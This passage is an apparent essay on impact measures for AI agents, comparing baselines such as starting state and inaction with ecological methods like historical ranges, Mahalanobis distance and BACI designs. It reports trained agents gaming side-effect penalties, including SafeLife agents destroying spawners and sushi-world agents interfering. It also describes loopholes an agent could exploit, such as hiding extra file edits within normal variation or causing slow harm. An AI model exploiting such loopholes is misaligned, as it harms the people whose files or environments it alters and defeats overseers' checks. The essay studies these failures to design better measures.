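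A forest closely resembles itself a year earlier, because most of the trees are the same. A thousand annual records of one forest therefore contain much less information than records of a thousand separate forests. Researchers reduced this problem in the simulated histories for LANDFIRE, a project that maps vegetation and fire across the United States, by taking one reading every 50 years, which gives only about 20 readings per thousand simulated years.

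A range also needs a deviation measure. Keane and colleagues describe one, Sorensen's index, which compares the present landscape with m historical ones:

similarity = 100 × Σ_j Σ_i min(A_i, B_ij) / (m × total area)

A_i is the area of vegetation type i today and B_ij is its area in historical landscape j. Suppose today's landscape is 60% young, 30% mature and 10% old forest, and the two historical landscapes are 20/30/50 and 40/40/20. Today's landscape shares 60% of its area with the first and 80% with the second, so its average similarity is 70%. The two historical landscapes also share only 70% with each other, so today's 30% departure is no larger than the difference between them. The score means little until we know how much undisturbed landscapes differ among themselves, and it also depends on how finely the assessor divides the vegetation types.

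A historical record contains only one of the many sequences of fires that the same climate could have produced, so it tends to understate the variability. Simulation has become the most common way to estimate the full range. Nonaka and Spies (2005), in *Historical Range of Variability in Landscape Structure*, ran a fire model of the 2-million-hectare Oregon Coast Range 200 times, simulating 1,000 years in each run. They took one random moment from each run, which gave them 200 independent landscapes. The real landscape of 1996 had too much young forest and too little old growth to fall within the resulting range.

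They then simulated what would happen if people stopped managing the forest and left it to wildfire. The landscape moved further from the historical range for the first hundred years, then turned back, but took many more centuries to reach it. Restoring the natural process does not quickly restore the natural state when logging and human-caused fires have left so much young forest.

### When the climate leaves the range

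A historical range is useful today only if the conditions that produced it persist. Hydrologists call this assumption *stationarity*, the idea that a system fluctuates within limits that stay the same. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly and colleagues argued that climate change had made the assumption untenable for planning water supplies. Millar extends the objection to forests. She notes that most historical ranges come from the centuries just before Euro-American settlement, during the Little Ice Age, a cold period from about 1400 to 1920. A manager who restores a forest to that range prepares it for a climate colder than today's and much colder than the future climate.

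A longer window doesn't solve the problem, because a range that spans two climates may describe neither. The 2,000 years used in the Columbia basin include both the Little Ice Age and a warm, dry medieval period. Sequoia groves burned often and in small patches during the medieval warmth, then less often and over larger areas in the cold centuries. In 1999, Stephenson still defended the last thousand years as a reference for the groves, arguing that the climate of the preceding decades was within that period's range, though near its warm, wet end. That argument weakens as warming continues.

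Millar concludes that no historical period is suitable for setting targets, though she makes a partial exception for severely damaged places that need rebuilding. At Mono Lake in California, which shrank after Los Angeles diverted its streams, planners combined knowledge of the earlier lake with climate projections and a model of its water balance. In less damaged places, she would use history to learn how species respond to change.

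Keane and colleagues reply that, for now, they expect past ranges to be less uncertain than forecasts. Projections of warming ran from 1.6 to 8°C, a far wider spread than the climate variation of the past two or three centuries, and ecological models add further errors. The major global vegetation models failed to predict an enormous outbreak of mountain pine beetles in western North America because most did not include insects. Keane and colleagues suggest using a simulated "future range and variation" alongside the historical one.

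The reply is only partly convincing, because a precise historical range is not much help if it describes a climate that no longer exists. The reply is strongest for the near term, while the climate still resembles the past, and Keane and colleagues call the assumption that history reflects future conditions overly simplistic. Thompson, Duncan and Johnson (2009), in *Is There Potential for the Historical Range of Variability to Guide Conservation*, found that land development was also a major obstacle to managing by historical ranges in the Oregon Coast Range. Keane and Loehman (2019), in *Historical range and variation (HRV)*, still recommend the historical range as a benchmark for judging how far a landscape has departed from healthy conditions, while discussing its limits under future climates.

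### References that move

Another response is to let the reference change as the environment does. Hiers, Mitchell and colleagues (2012), in *The dynamic reference concept*, did this for longleaf pine forest at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. They measured good-quality reference plots and plots under restoration over the same years, and judged success by whether the restored plots moved towards the current condition of the reference plots. A warmer climate affects both sets of plots, so it should not count against the restoration.

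Their deviation measure was the Mahalanobis distance, D, which takes account of how much the reference plots vary:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x describes the site, μ is the average of the reference plots, and S contains the variances and covariances of those plots. Suppose grass cover has a standard deviation of 10 points among reference plots, oak cover has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. A site 12 points from the average in grass and 1 point in oak has D² = 1.2² + 0.5² = 1.69. A site 6 points from the average in each has D² = 0.6² + 3² = 9.36. For two normally distributed features, 90% of undisturbed plots have a D² below 4.61, so the first site passes and the second fails. Plain state distance would put the first site farther from the reference, at 12.0 compared with 8.5 for the second.

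Hiers and colleagues used a 90% region of this kind to choose their reference plots. Restoration plots that burned more often moved faster towards the reference, and the reference plots changed less under frequent fire. The method depends on good plots surviving nearby.

Neither a fixed range nor a moving one records the order of events. Suppose shrubs in undisturbed meadows increase from 10 to 20, 35 and then 50 over four surveys. A meadow that goes from 50 to 35, 20 and then 10 stays within the range throughout, but it is losing shrubs when it should be gaining them. Sánchez-Pinillos, Dakos and Kéfi (2024) make this criticism in *Ecological dynamic regimes* and propose using whole trajectories as the reference.

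Their method treats each site's history as a path through a space in which similar communities lie close together. A clustering program groups similar undisturbed paths into a *dynamic regime*, and another procedure finds representative paths through the densest part of each group. An assessor can then check whether a disturbed site stays in its regime, leaves and returns, or joins a different one. In a simulated example, three communities each lost 75% of one species. The community that changed least at first moved to a different regime and never recovered, while another was pushed towards the edge of its regime but came back. A penalty on immediate change would have been smallest for the community with the lasting damage.

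The method is young and needs a lot of data. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Sánchez-Pinillos, Kéfi and colleagues introduced it and tried it on long-term plots in Canadian boreal forest. RDocumentation's *ecoregime* page describes software for the analysis. Recent interest has come from microbiology, where researchers can follow many copies of a community through many generations. *Microbiome assembly statistics toward ecosystem-scale insights, forecasting, and management* recommends the framework for measuring how far replicate communities diverge and how much a shock such as an antibiotic changes them. *Stochastic Forces in Microbial Community Assembly* analyses soil and freshwater microbes started at four dilutions. It considers the possibility that early chance events determine which stable conditions a community can reach later. If so, even communities in identical surroundings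 would not all have the same reference.

### What an AI baseline would need

If an agent's surroundings vary on their own, its baseline should be a distribution of states, like SafeLife's sample of states reached when the agent does nothing. The deviation measure should also scale each difference by how much that quantity usually varies, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

But a distribution can give an agent too much freedom. Suppose staff in an office edit an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, so that the middle 90% of days have roughly 24 to 56 edits. On a quiet day with 25 edits, an agent could alter 30 more files and the total of 55 would still look normal. The forest managers who justified logging by past windstorms reasoned similarly. Training could lead an agent to exploit this gap, so an impact measure should not exempt a change from a penalty just because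 the total stays within the range.

The designer must also state the time window. A week of office records misses the work done at the end of each month, while ten years of records include software that the office no longer uses. An operator who wants a lenient test could choose a long window and use the plain range. Fixing the window and the percentiles before the agent starts would remove that option.

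Finally, the baseline needs a forecast, because past records describe the world before the agent arrived, and the world may have changed since. In the Oregon simulations the landscape first moved the wrong way, so the forecast has to cover the intermediate states as well as the final one. Forecasts also become less precise over time. If a quantity changes each day by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of a forecast t days ahead is 2√t. If an agent shifts the quantity by 10 units on the first day, that shift equals 5 standard deviations at the end of the day, 1.6 after 10 days, and 0.5 after 100 days, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a single run. A short forecast would detect the shift but miss any harm that takes months to appear.

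## State distance in environments that change by themselves

State distance works well as a deviation measure when the agent is the only source of change. Suppose instead that people in an office add one file to a shared folder every hour for 20 hours, and that an agent's task is to add 2 reports. The agent can do nothing, add the reports, or add the reports and also delete each file that its colleagues create. If we measure state distance by the number of files, the final penalties are:

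| What the agent does | Net change in files | Distance from the starting state | Distance from the inaction baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | +20 | 20 | 0 |
| Adds 2 reports | +22 | 22 | 2 |
| Adds 2 reports and deletes its colleagues' files | +2 | 2 | 18 |

The starting-state baseline gives the lowest penalty to the agent that destroyed 20 files. The inaction baseline ranks the three policies sensibly.

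Adjusting β doesn't fix the starting-state baseline. Deleting the files lowers the final penalty by 20β, so if the time and effort of deleting them reduce the agent's reward by 5 units, the agent still gains from the deletions whenever β is above 0.25. A designer who notices side effects and raises β makes the deletions more attractive. The incentive also grows with time, because after 200 hours the deletions lower the penalty by 200β.

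The direction of the drift matters too. If the colleagues delete one file an hour instead, the idle agent scores 20 against the starting state and the agent that adds 2 reports scores 18, so the reports now reduce the penalty. Drift with no overall direction can also exceed the agent's own effect. If the number of files changes by a random amount each hour, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then after 20 hours it will be on average about 3.6 away from its starting value, which is more than the 2 files the task requires.

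*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for this kind of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is removed and only the side-effect term remains, some policy does better than the default policy, such as doing nothing. In the folder example, the starting-state baseline fails this test because an idle agent gets a penalty of 20, while an agent that deletes every new file gets 0. The inaction baseline passes because the idle agent already has the lowest possible penalty.

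### The sushi conveyor

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used a small grid world based on a conveyor-belt restaurant to test for interference. The belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can take a route that avoids the belt or an equally long one that knocks the dish off.

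The experiment combined each of the three standard baselines with three deviation measures. *Unreachability* is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline. *Attainable utility* is the change in how much reward the agent could collect under a set of other reward functions. None of the three is a state distance, so the experiment also tests whether a more sophisticated measure can compensate for a bad baseline.

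Scores ran from 0, for taking the dish, to 1, for leaving it alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish and scored 0, even at the best of the eight values of β. They took it because removing the dish from the belt keeps states with an uneaten dish reachable. The agent can reach those states at the start, but not after the person eats the sushi. With either inaction baseline, all three measures produced nearly perfect scores.

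With the unreachability penalty, the agent left the sushi alone even when the baseline was the starting state, but only because the measure is so crude. The agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so both routes received the maximum penalty of 1 and the penalty didn't affect its choice. In an environment where blocking a natural change would keep the starting state reachable, the same measure would give the agent an incentive to block it.

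The two routes were equally long, so interfering did not lengthen the agent's path, and the experiment shows only the direction of the incentive. In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used a version in which taking the dish required a longer path. An agent that earned extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable still took the dish in every episode. When the researchers withheld that reward for tasks that would have become impossible if the agent had done nothing, the agent never took the dish. With neural networks that only approximated the reward, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without this correction and 0.05 times with it.

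### Growth and damage in SafeLife

The sushi restaurant has one moving object, but the boards in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley's test environment, are full of patterns that grow, move and die. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life. A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and all other cells stay as they are. These rules produce some patterns that never change, some that oscillate and some that spread chaotically.

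The agent moves around the board and can add or remove living cells next to it. In one task it earns three points for each living cell it creates in marked squares, and in the other it earns one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns have no effect on the reward, so damage to them is a side effect. Some boards contain *spawners*, which randomly create living cells beside themselves. These cells grow into yellow patterns.

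Yellow patterns are robust and soon grow back if the agent walks through them. Some boards also have green oscillating patterns, which are fragile and do not recover. Walking through either has a similar immediate effect, so a penalty on immediate state distance is similar for both. A safe agent should walk through the yellow pattern, but an agent without a penalty tends to walk through the green one because that route is easier.

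Wainwright and Eckersley calculate the side-effect score after an episode of t steps as follows:

1. They run a copy of the starting board for t steps without the agent, then record the next 1,000 states.
2. They let the board that the agent left behind continue for 1,000 steps and record those states.
3. For each type of cell, they calculate how often it occupies each square in each set of states. This gives two maps of average density.
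4. They calculate the *earth-mover distance* between the two maps, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other if the living cells were piles of earth.

The earth-mover distance assigns a value of tanh(k/5) to moving a cell by k squares, which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten. It assigns 1 to creating or destroying a cell. A simple count of changed squares would treat a pattern shifted by one square much like one moved across the board. The earth-mover distance also gives small values for two chaotic regions with similar average densities, even if no moment in one matches any moment in the other.

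Taking all 1,000 states from a single run requires the environment to be approximately *ergodic*, meaning that an average over a long stretch of one run equals an average over many separate runs. This assumption is reasonable in SafeLife, where patterns settle or regrow in far fewer than 1,000 steps. It fails when a chance event has a lasting effect. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The vase then stays either intact or broken for the rest of the run, so the states after the visit can't be used to estimate the 10% probability.

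Averaging over many runs would recover the 10% chance that the person breaks the vase, but it can bring back the incentive to interfere. Suppose we compare each actual outcome with a baseline of "0.1 broken vases". An idle agent is 0.9 away when the person breaks the vase and 0.1 away otherwise, for an average of 0.18. An agent that always keeps the person out is only 0.1 away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent with what would have happened on that occasion, but they do not know how to do this outside a simulator. SafeLife avoids the problem by comparing one distribution with another.

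Two agent-free samples of the yellow patterns differ by roughly 10%, so their noise floor is about 0.1. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sampled states, so halving it takes 4,000 states and reducing it to 0.01 takes 100,000.

### Why the agents destroyed new growth

Wainwright and Eckersley used this score only for testing. In training they used a much cheaper penalty, a state distance with a starting-state baseline. The agent lost β points for each cell that differed from the starting board and got them back if the cell returned to its original value. Cells containing the agent or its goals were exempt. The trained agents then played 100 test levels ten times each. On boards with spawners, the average results were:

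| Task | β | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create cells | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Create cells | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Create cells | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Create cells | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Remove red cells | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove red cells | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove red cells | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
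| Remove red cells | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The most revealing case is the removal task with β = 0.5, where disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 without a penalty, about the noise floor, to 0.91 with one. Episodes also lengthened from 131 steps to 988 on average, close to the limit of 1,000. The agent still completed nearly as much of the task as it did without a penalty and did slightly less damage to the green patterns, so a designer who checked only those two columns would think the penalty was working.

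The agent destroyed newly grown patterns to bring the board closer to its starting state. It lost β points for each new yellow cell and regained them by removing the cell. Wainwright and Eckersley report that an agent in an otherwise empty region destroys the spawners instead of letting them create anything. This lowers the total penalty, because destroying a spawner changes one cell and prevents the penalty for every cell it would have produced.

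Fire crews in the sequoia groves did something similar when they protected the existing trees by putting out the fires that new sequoias needed. The crews had a separate reason to fight fires, though, while the SafeLife agent gained only a lower penalty from destroying yellow cells.

The effect differed between tasks. Agents trained to create cells left the yellow patterns alone until β reached 1.5, when they almost stopped working on the task. Agents trained to remove cells may simply have been better at destroying things. At β = 1.5 they also disturbed very little, but completed only 1% of their task.

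On boards without spawners, the same penalty was moderately useful. In the removal task, β = 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 but also reduced task completion from 0.76 to 0.70. On the levels with both fragile and robust patterns, where the agent only had to find the exit, β = 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage. That result is weaker evidence against the penalty, because these agents had no memory and often got stuck in loops even without the penalty.

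### Later tests

The SafeLife results are old, and they came from small four-layer networks far less capable than current systems. But the incentive to block drift comes from how the penalty is calculated, so a more capable agent should block drift more effectively.

In two tests from the following year, the penalty worked poorly on changing boards. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained SafeLife agents with a similar starting-state penalty. On two of the three tasks without spawners, the penalty prevented more damage to green patterns than their proposed attainable-utility method. They explain that on a static board, distance from the starting state closely tracks this damage. When they added spawners, the penalised agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

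*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) compares SafeLife's penalty with its own method, in which a second agent trained only for safety influences the first agent's choices. On removal levels with natural change, the penalised agent failed to learn the task and had very few side effects because it did very little. On creation levels with natural change, it performed about as well as the versions of SARL that reused a safety agent from another task. A low side-effect score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the task the agent completed.

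Recent tests of language-model agents handle natural change by checking what the agent itself changed instead of comparing states. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which messages arrive and appointments change while the agent is working. Its checker compares the agent's state-changing actions with a list that human annotators prepared. Reading does not count against the agent, and neither does an email that somebody else sends. The checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also counts the agent's unauthorised changes.

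This works because software can log who made each change. However, the number of actions is a poor measure of their consequences, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* does not assess how severe those were. An unauthorised edit that nobody notices and one that cancels a hundred people's appointments could each count as a single action.

Drift can also mislead the agent about the present state. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the location of a clinic session after an agent had read it but before the agent booked. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the final page gave no extra information, in 2 when the page included a reminder to check the source, and in 15 when the page displayed the new location. In a similar test with insurance claims, the same model checked again without a reminder and succeeded in all 10 tasks. An agent that must estimate its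 own baseline could repeat the clinic mistake by assuming that everything it read at the start would have stayed the same if it had not acted.

### How ecologists measure distance between communities

A lake has no log of who changed what, so ecologists usually have to compare states. One of their most common measures is the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, which Roger Bray and John Curtis published in 1957. For two communities with x_i and y_i individuals of species i, it is

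d = Σ_i |x_i − y_i| / Σ_i (x_i + y_i)

Bray-Curtis dissimilarity runs from 0 for identical communities to 1 for communities with no species in common. *Reference-free k-mer based dissimilarity measures for metagenomes comparison* describes it as the number of individuals in one sample that have no partner of the same species in the other, divided by the average sample size.

Suppose a meadow has 60 clover plants, 30 grasses and 10 orchids. In one future it has 40 clovers, 50 grasses and 10 orchids, and in another it has 60 clovers, 40 grasses and no orchids. The Bray–Curtis dissimilarity from today's meadow is (20 + 20 + 0)/200 = 0.20 in the first case and (0 + 10 + 10)/200 = 0.10 in the second. The shift between two common species therefore counts as twice as large a change as the loss of the orchids. *The Power of Microbiome Studies* notes that Bray–Curtis gives more weight to common taxa.

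The Jaccard distance, which depends only on which species are present, reverses the order. It is the fraction of species in the combined list for both communities that are found in only one of them, so it is 0 for the first future and 1/3 for the second. Neither measure accounts for how similar two species are. The earth-mover distance accounts for how close two positions are, so moving a cell by one square counts as a smaller change than destroying it, but someone has to decide how far apart any two positions, or species, should be.

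Distance also doesn't show whether a community has gained or lost species. Suppose a site has 10 species. If 4 of them disappear and 4 new ones arrive, the Sørensen dissimilarity, which counts species much as Bray–Curtis counts individuals, is 8/20 = 0.40. If 4 disappear and none arrive, it is only 4/16 = 0.25, even though the site now has fewer species. *Silent changes in taxonomic, functional and phylogenetic diversity of birds* compares a Chinese nature reserve in 2014 and 2022. To avoid this confusion, it separates *turnover*, the replacement of some species by others, from the part of the dissimilarity that reflects loss.

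Species turnover is common. Dornelas and colleagues (2014) found that species turned over in local communities without a systematic loss of richness, the number of species present, although other ecologists later disputed the finding. *Temporal change in urban fish biodiversity* found that gains made up 59% of the average change at its sites and losses 41%. An agent whose impact is measured against the starting state would have an incentive to prevent both gains and losses. People also cause turnover by introducing species and altering habitats, so it is not necessarily natural or harmless. If an agent replaced each native species with a different weed, a measure of richness alone would show no change.

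### Dividing by the system's own variation

Ecologists rarely interpret a raw distance on its own. Legendre (2019), in *A temporal beta‐diversity index to identify sites that have changed*, measures how much the community at each site changed between two surveys, splits the change into losses and gains, and tests whether the change is exceptional compared with what surveyors could have observed there anyway. *Degrees of compositional shift in tree communities* (2020) compares the change in a forest's composition with the background turnover of individual trees. If 20 of 100 trees die and are replaced, the turnover of individuals is 20%. If 15 of the new trees belong to the same species as the ones they replaced, the composition has shifted by 5%, a quarter of the turnover.

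For an impact measure, the equivalent is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is simply

scaled deviation = |x − μ| / σ

Here x is the current value, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation at the same moment in runs without the agent. Suppose that after 20 hours in those runs, the shared folder has on average 20 more files than at the start, with a standard deviation of 4. An agent that puts the total 2 above average scores 0.5, and one that puts it 18 below average scores 4.5. The scaling also gives unusual changes higher scores. If the number of administrator accounts normally has a standard deviation of 0.1, one extra account scores 10, while one extra file scores 0.25. A quantity that never varies has a σ of zero, so the designer has to set a minimum σ.

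Dividing the penalty by the variation doesn't correct for a bad baseline. If we keep the starting state as the reference and divide by 4, the three final penalties in the folder example become 5, 5.5 and 0.5, and the agent that deletes its colleagues' files still gets the lowest penalty. The measure has to subtract the expected drift before it divides by the variation.

Even if the measure uses the right average, the agent can lower its score by suppressing variation. If the values follow a normal distribution, an idle agent has an average scaled deviation of about 0.8 because the system fluctuates. An agent that holds the quantity exactly at its average scores 0. To remove this incentive, the measure must also compare how much the quantity varies with and without the agent.

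Slow harm is harder for a state-distance measure to detect. Suppose the fish count in a lake averages 100 and varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 10. An agent that controls the outflow reduces the average by 0.5 fish a year. If the measure ignores anything within two standard deviations of the original average, the average takes 40 years to reach that limit, by which time the lake has lost a fifth of its fish.

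Removing the threshold helps only a little. After ten years the average count has fallen by 5, or half a standard deviation, but the expected penalty has risen only from 0.80 to 0.90. In some years the count would naturally be well above 100, and the agent's damage then brings it closer to 100 and lowers the penalty. Small harms to a noisy quantity therefore add little to the expected penalty, and training could steer an agent towards them. A highly variable quantity can still be important, as with a rare species whose numbers swing widely from year to year.

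Averaging the annual counts gives earlier warning. After 18 years, their mean is 4.75 below the baseline of 100, with a standard error of 2.36, so the difference is about two standard errors. The expected loss by then is 9 fish instead of 20. This calculation depends on the years being independent. If each year's random change has a standard deviation of 2 and carries over into the next year, the agent's effect takes 64 years to reach two standard deviations, by which time the loss is 32 fish. Averaging the counts does not help in that case.

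## Separating an agent's effect from background change

A record of one lake cannot show whether its fish are declining because of an agent or because of a run of dry years. Ecologists therefore also count the fish in a control, a similar lake with the same weather but without the disturbance. The standard version of this comparison is the before-after-control-impact design, or BACI, which needs counts from both places before and after the disturbance begins:

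| Site | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affected | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Control | 48 | 40 | −8 |

An ecologist who looks only at the affected site makes a *before-after* comparison and estimates the effect at −20. But the control lost 8 fish over the same period, so part of that decline would probably have happened anyway. An ecologist who arrives afterwards and compares the two sites makes a *control-impact* comparison, which gives 30 − 40 = −10. This ignores the affected site's head start of 2 fish. BACI corrects for both:

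effect = (30 − 50) − (40 − 48) = −12

If the affected site had changed as the control did, its fish count would have fallen from 50 to 42. The actual count is 12 lower.

The starting-state baseline is a before-after comparison, so it penalised an idle agent for files its colleagues added to a shared folder.

### What the subtraction takes for granted

The expected value of 42 depends on assuming that the two sites would have changed in parallel without the disturbance. "In parallel" can mean that both would have lost the same number of animals or the same proportion, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose an affected site falls from 100 birds to 60 while its control falls from 20 to 10. If undisturbed sites lose equal numbers, the affected site should have 90 birds, and the disturbance removed 30. If they lose equal proportions, it should have 50, and the disturbance added 10. Hurlbert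 (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, objected that ecologists would have to make this choice arbitrarily.

BACI also requires a control that the disturbance does not reach. Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, say the control should be far enough from a discharge to be largely beyond its influence, yet close enough to have the same weather. If the disturbance spreads too widely, no such place exists. In the fish example, if the disturbance had caused 3 of the 8 losses at the control, the background decline would have been only 5 and the true effect −15. If 3 fish had instead fled from the affected site to the control, the background decline would have been 11 and the true effect −9.

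Finally, a study needs enough controls to show how much change varies among undisturbed sites. With only one control, nobody can tell whether a gap of 12 fish is unusual.

### From one control to several

Hurlbert's paper is best known for criticizing studies with too few independent sites. In one of his examples, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster in 1 metre of water than in 10. The ecologist puts eight bags of leaves at one spot at each depth and finds a significant difference. The result shows that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert called this error *pseudoreplication*, which means treating repeated measurements of one site as independent repeats of a treatment when testing for its effect. He found it in 27% of 176 experimental studies, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

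Hurlbert made the same objection to an early form of BACI, in which an ecologist takes several samples upstream and downstream of a waste pipe, once before the discharge starts and once after. A statistical test can show that the two stretches changed differently, but two stretches of a river always change relative to each other. He noted from an earlier experiment that even aquaria set up the same way tend to diverge. He recommended that ecologists with only one affected site present graphs and tables without a significance test. He praised experiments that added fertiliser to whole Canadian lakes, which produced convincing results with no replicate lakes and almost no significance tests.

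Stewart-Oaten and colleagues agreed that one date before and one after are useless on their own, but they thought that more dates could rescue the design:

1. Measure both sites at the same time, on many dates before and after the disturbance starts.
2. For each date, subtract the control's value from the affected site's value, which leaves one number per date.
3. Compare the average difference before with the average difference after, and use the variation between dates to judge how much could be chance.

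Step 2 removes the effect of a storm that hits both sites equally. Step 3 uses the variation between dates because the aim is to estimate the average population that the site's conditions tend to produce, and the population on any one day may differ from that average. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues explain this average with a thought experiment. If we could rerun history many times with the same seasons, currents and power plant, chance births and storms would produce a different series of counts each time. The plant's effect, if any, is a change in the average over all these runs. Fifty samples taken on one day measure that day's population precisely, but they don't show how far it was from the average.

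Stewart-Oaten and colleagues checked the premises against surveys made near the San Onofre nuclear plant in California before it started up. For one small arthropod, the difference between the sites grew whenever the animal was abundant. Taking logarithms, which turns equal proportions into equal differences, largely removed the pattern. For a marine worm, the difference was already shrinking before startup. The researchers would give up on detecting an effect on such a species, because correcting for the trend would require guessing how it would have continued.

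The differences must also be independent from one date to the next. If consecutive differences have a correlation of p, the test statistic is too large by a factor of about √((1 + p)/(1 − p)). A correlation of 0.2 inflates it by 22%, and a correlation of 0.6 doubles it. Taking more samples doesn't reduce this error.

Sampling on more dates also cannot rule out a large, lasting event that affects only one of the sites at about the time the plant opens. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues thought such an event would probably be noticed in the open ocean. But Underwood (1994), in *On beyond BACI*, called conclusions from a single control "illogical" and proposed comparing the one affected site with several controls.

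Suppose five controls change by −14, −8, −6, −3 and +1. Their average is −6 and their standard deviation is 5.6. The affected site's change of −20 is 14 below the average, or about 2.3 times the standard error for comparing one site with five. If the changes are normally distributed, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time with so few controls. The evidence is therefore weaker than it looked with a single control.

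With several control sites, ecologists can also detect a disturbance that makes a population fluctuate more widely without changing its average size. But Underwood found that when the sites fluctuate out of step with one another, these designs generally have low statistical power and therefore often miss real effects.

### How often simpler designs go wrong

Christie, Amano and colleagues, in *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses*, measured the cost of leaving out the control or the earlier counts. They simulated populations before and after a disturbance, with differences between sites and changes over time drawn from 47 real datasets. They then sampled each simulated population according to several designs:

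| Design | Correct direction | Correct direction and within 30% of the true effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BACI | at least 94.1% | at least 65.6% |
| Randomised experiment | at least 90.8% | at least 51.3% |
| Before-after | about 76.3% | at least 22.4% |
| Control-impact | about 74.7% | at least 20.4% |
| Affected site after the disturbance only | about 49.8% | at least 9.3% |

Using 50 sites of each type instead of 2 raised BACI's success rate in the last column by 26.7 percentage points. It raised the rates of the before-after and control-impact designs by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, because larger samples made their estimates more precise but no less biased. With two sites of each type, BACI's estimates were so noisy that they failed to exclude zero in about 45% of runs, but they excluded zero with the wrong sign in only about 1%.

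These figures overstate how well BACI performs. Christie and colleagues defined the true effect as the change at affected sites minus the change at controls, so apart from that effect, the sites changed in parallel by definition. This probably helps explain why BACI outperformed randomised experiments, which researchers usually trust most.

Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020) later used real data in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*. They took 49 environmental datasets with controls and earlier counts, and discarded parts of each to imitate simpler designs. Where the disturbance was not assigned at random, the estimated standard deviation of a design's bias across datasets was 0.017 for BACI with simple subtraction, 0.091 for control-impact and 0.645 for before-after. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.700, so the bias of a before-after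 comparison was typically almost as large as the effects it was supposed to measure.

The two studies differ on which half of BACI matters more. Before-after comparisons did slightly better than control-impact comparisons in the simulations but much worse in the real data. The ranking depends on whether sites differ more from each other or from their own past. The real-data estimates are also uncertain, because nobody knew the true effects and they were estimated with a model in which each design's errors average zero. The datasets came from a search for BACI studies, whose designers may have expected large background changes. Even so, Christie and colleagues found that only 23% of 4,260 conservation studies used BACI or a randomised design.

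### A control that runs in a simulator

When the control is an inaction baseline, the real environment and its simulated copy start in the same state, so the two "before" terms in the BACI formula cancel. A control-impact comparison is therefore enough, and the effect is the difference between the real environment and the copy afterwards.

The assumptions about the control then become assumptions about the simulator, because the simulated copy changes in parallel with the real environment only if the simulator predicts background change correctly. Extra runs, like Underwood's extra controls, show how much chance events alone can change the outcome. But all the runs share the simulator's faults, so adding more makes the prediction more precise without removing its bias.

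A designer could use BACI's subtraction to correct such a bias. Suppose that before the agent starts, the simulator predicts 53 fish when the lake has 50. After the agent starts, the simulator predicts 45 and the lake has 30. The lake now has 15 fewer fish than predicted, but the simulator was already 3 too high, so the corrected effect is −12. This correction only works if the simulator's error stays the same, which is the parallel premise again.

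The simulated control also requires a decision about what to remove. Removing the agent, as Armstrong and Levinstein do in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, can give a very different result from leaving it idle. For example, suppose the staff of an accounts office find 18 of every 20 invoice errors. Once the company installs an agent, they stop checking, and the agent finds 15. If the agent were idle, nobody would find any errors, so it gets credit for all 15. But the office finds 3 fewer than it would have if the company had never deployed the agent.

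Armstrong and Levinstein compare the probabilities of different futures with and without the AI, using a chosen set of features. They wanted this comparison for a very powerful AI whose goal might be unsafe, because many such goals become harmless if the AI's impact is low enough. The AI must still do something useful, so they add specific exceptions for the effects that people want.

Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, suggests listing a huge number of variables, such as stock prices, air pressure and the odds of films winning Oscars, and adding up the weighted deviations. The weights depend on the measure's purpose. If an AI looking for a cancer cure warms Venus by one degree, a measure of harmful side effects would give that change almost no weight, but a measure of low impact should give it a very large weight, because only an immensely powerful AI could affect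 Venus at all.

Armstrong and Levinstein also argue for coarse features, because too much detail leads an agent to base decisions on irrelevant differences. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that forecasts online sales, for which totals are more useful than a model of each customer.

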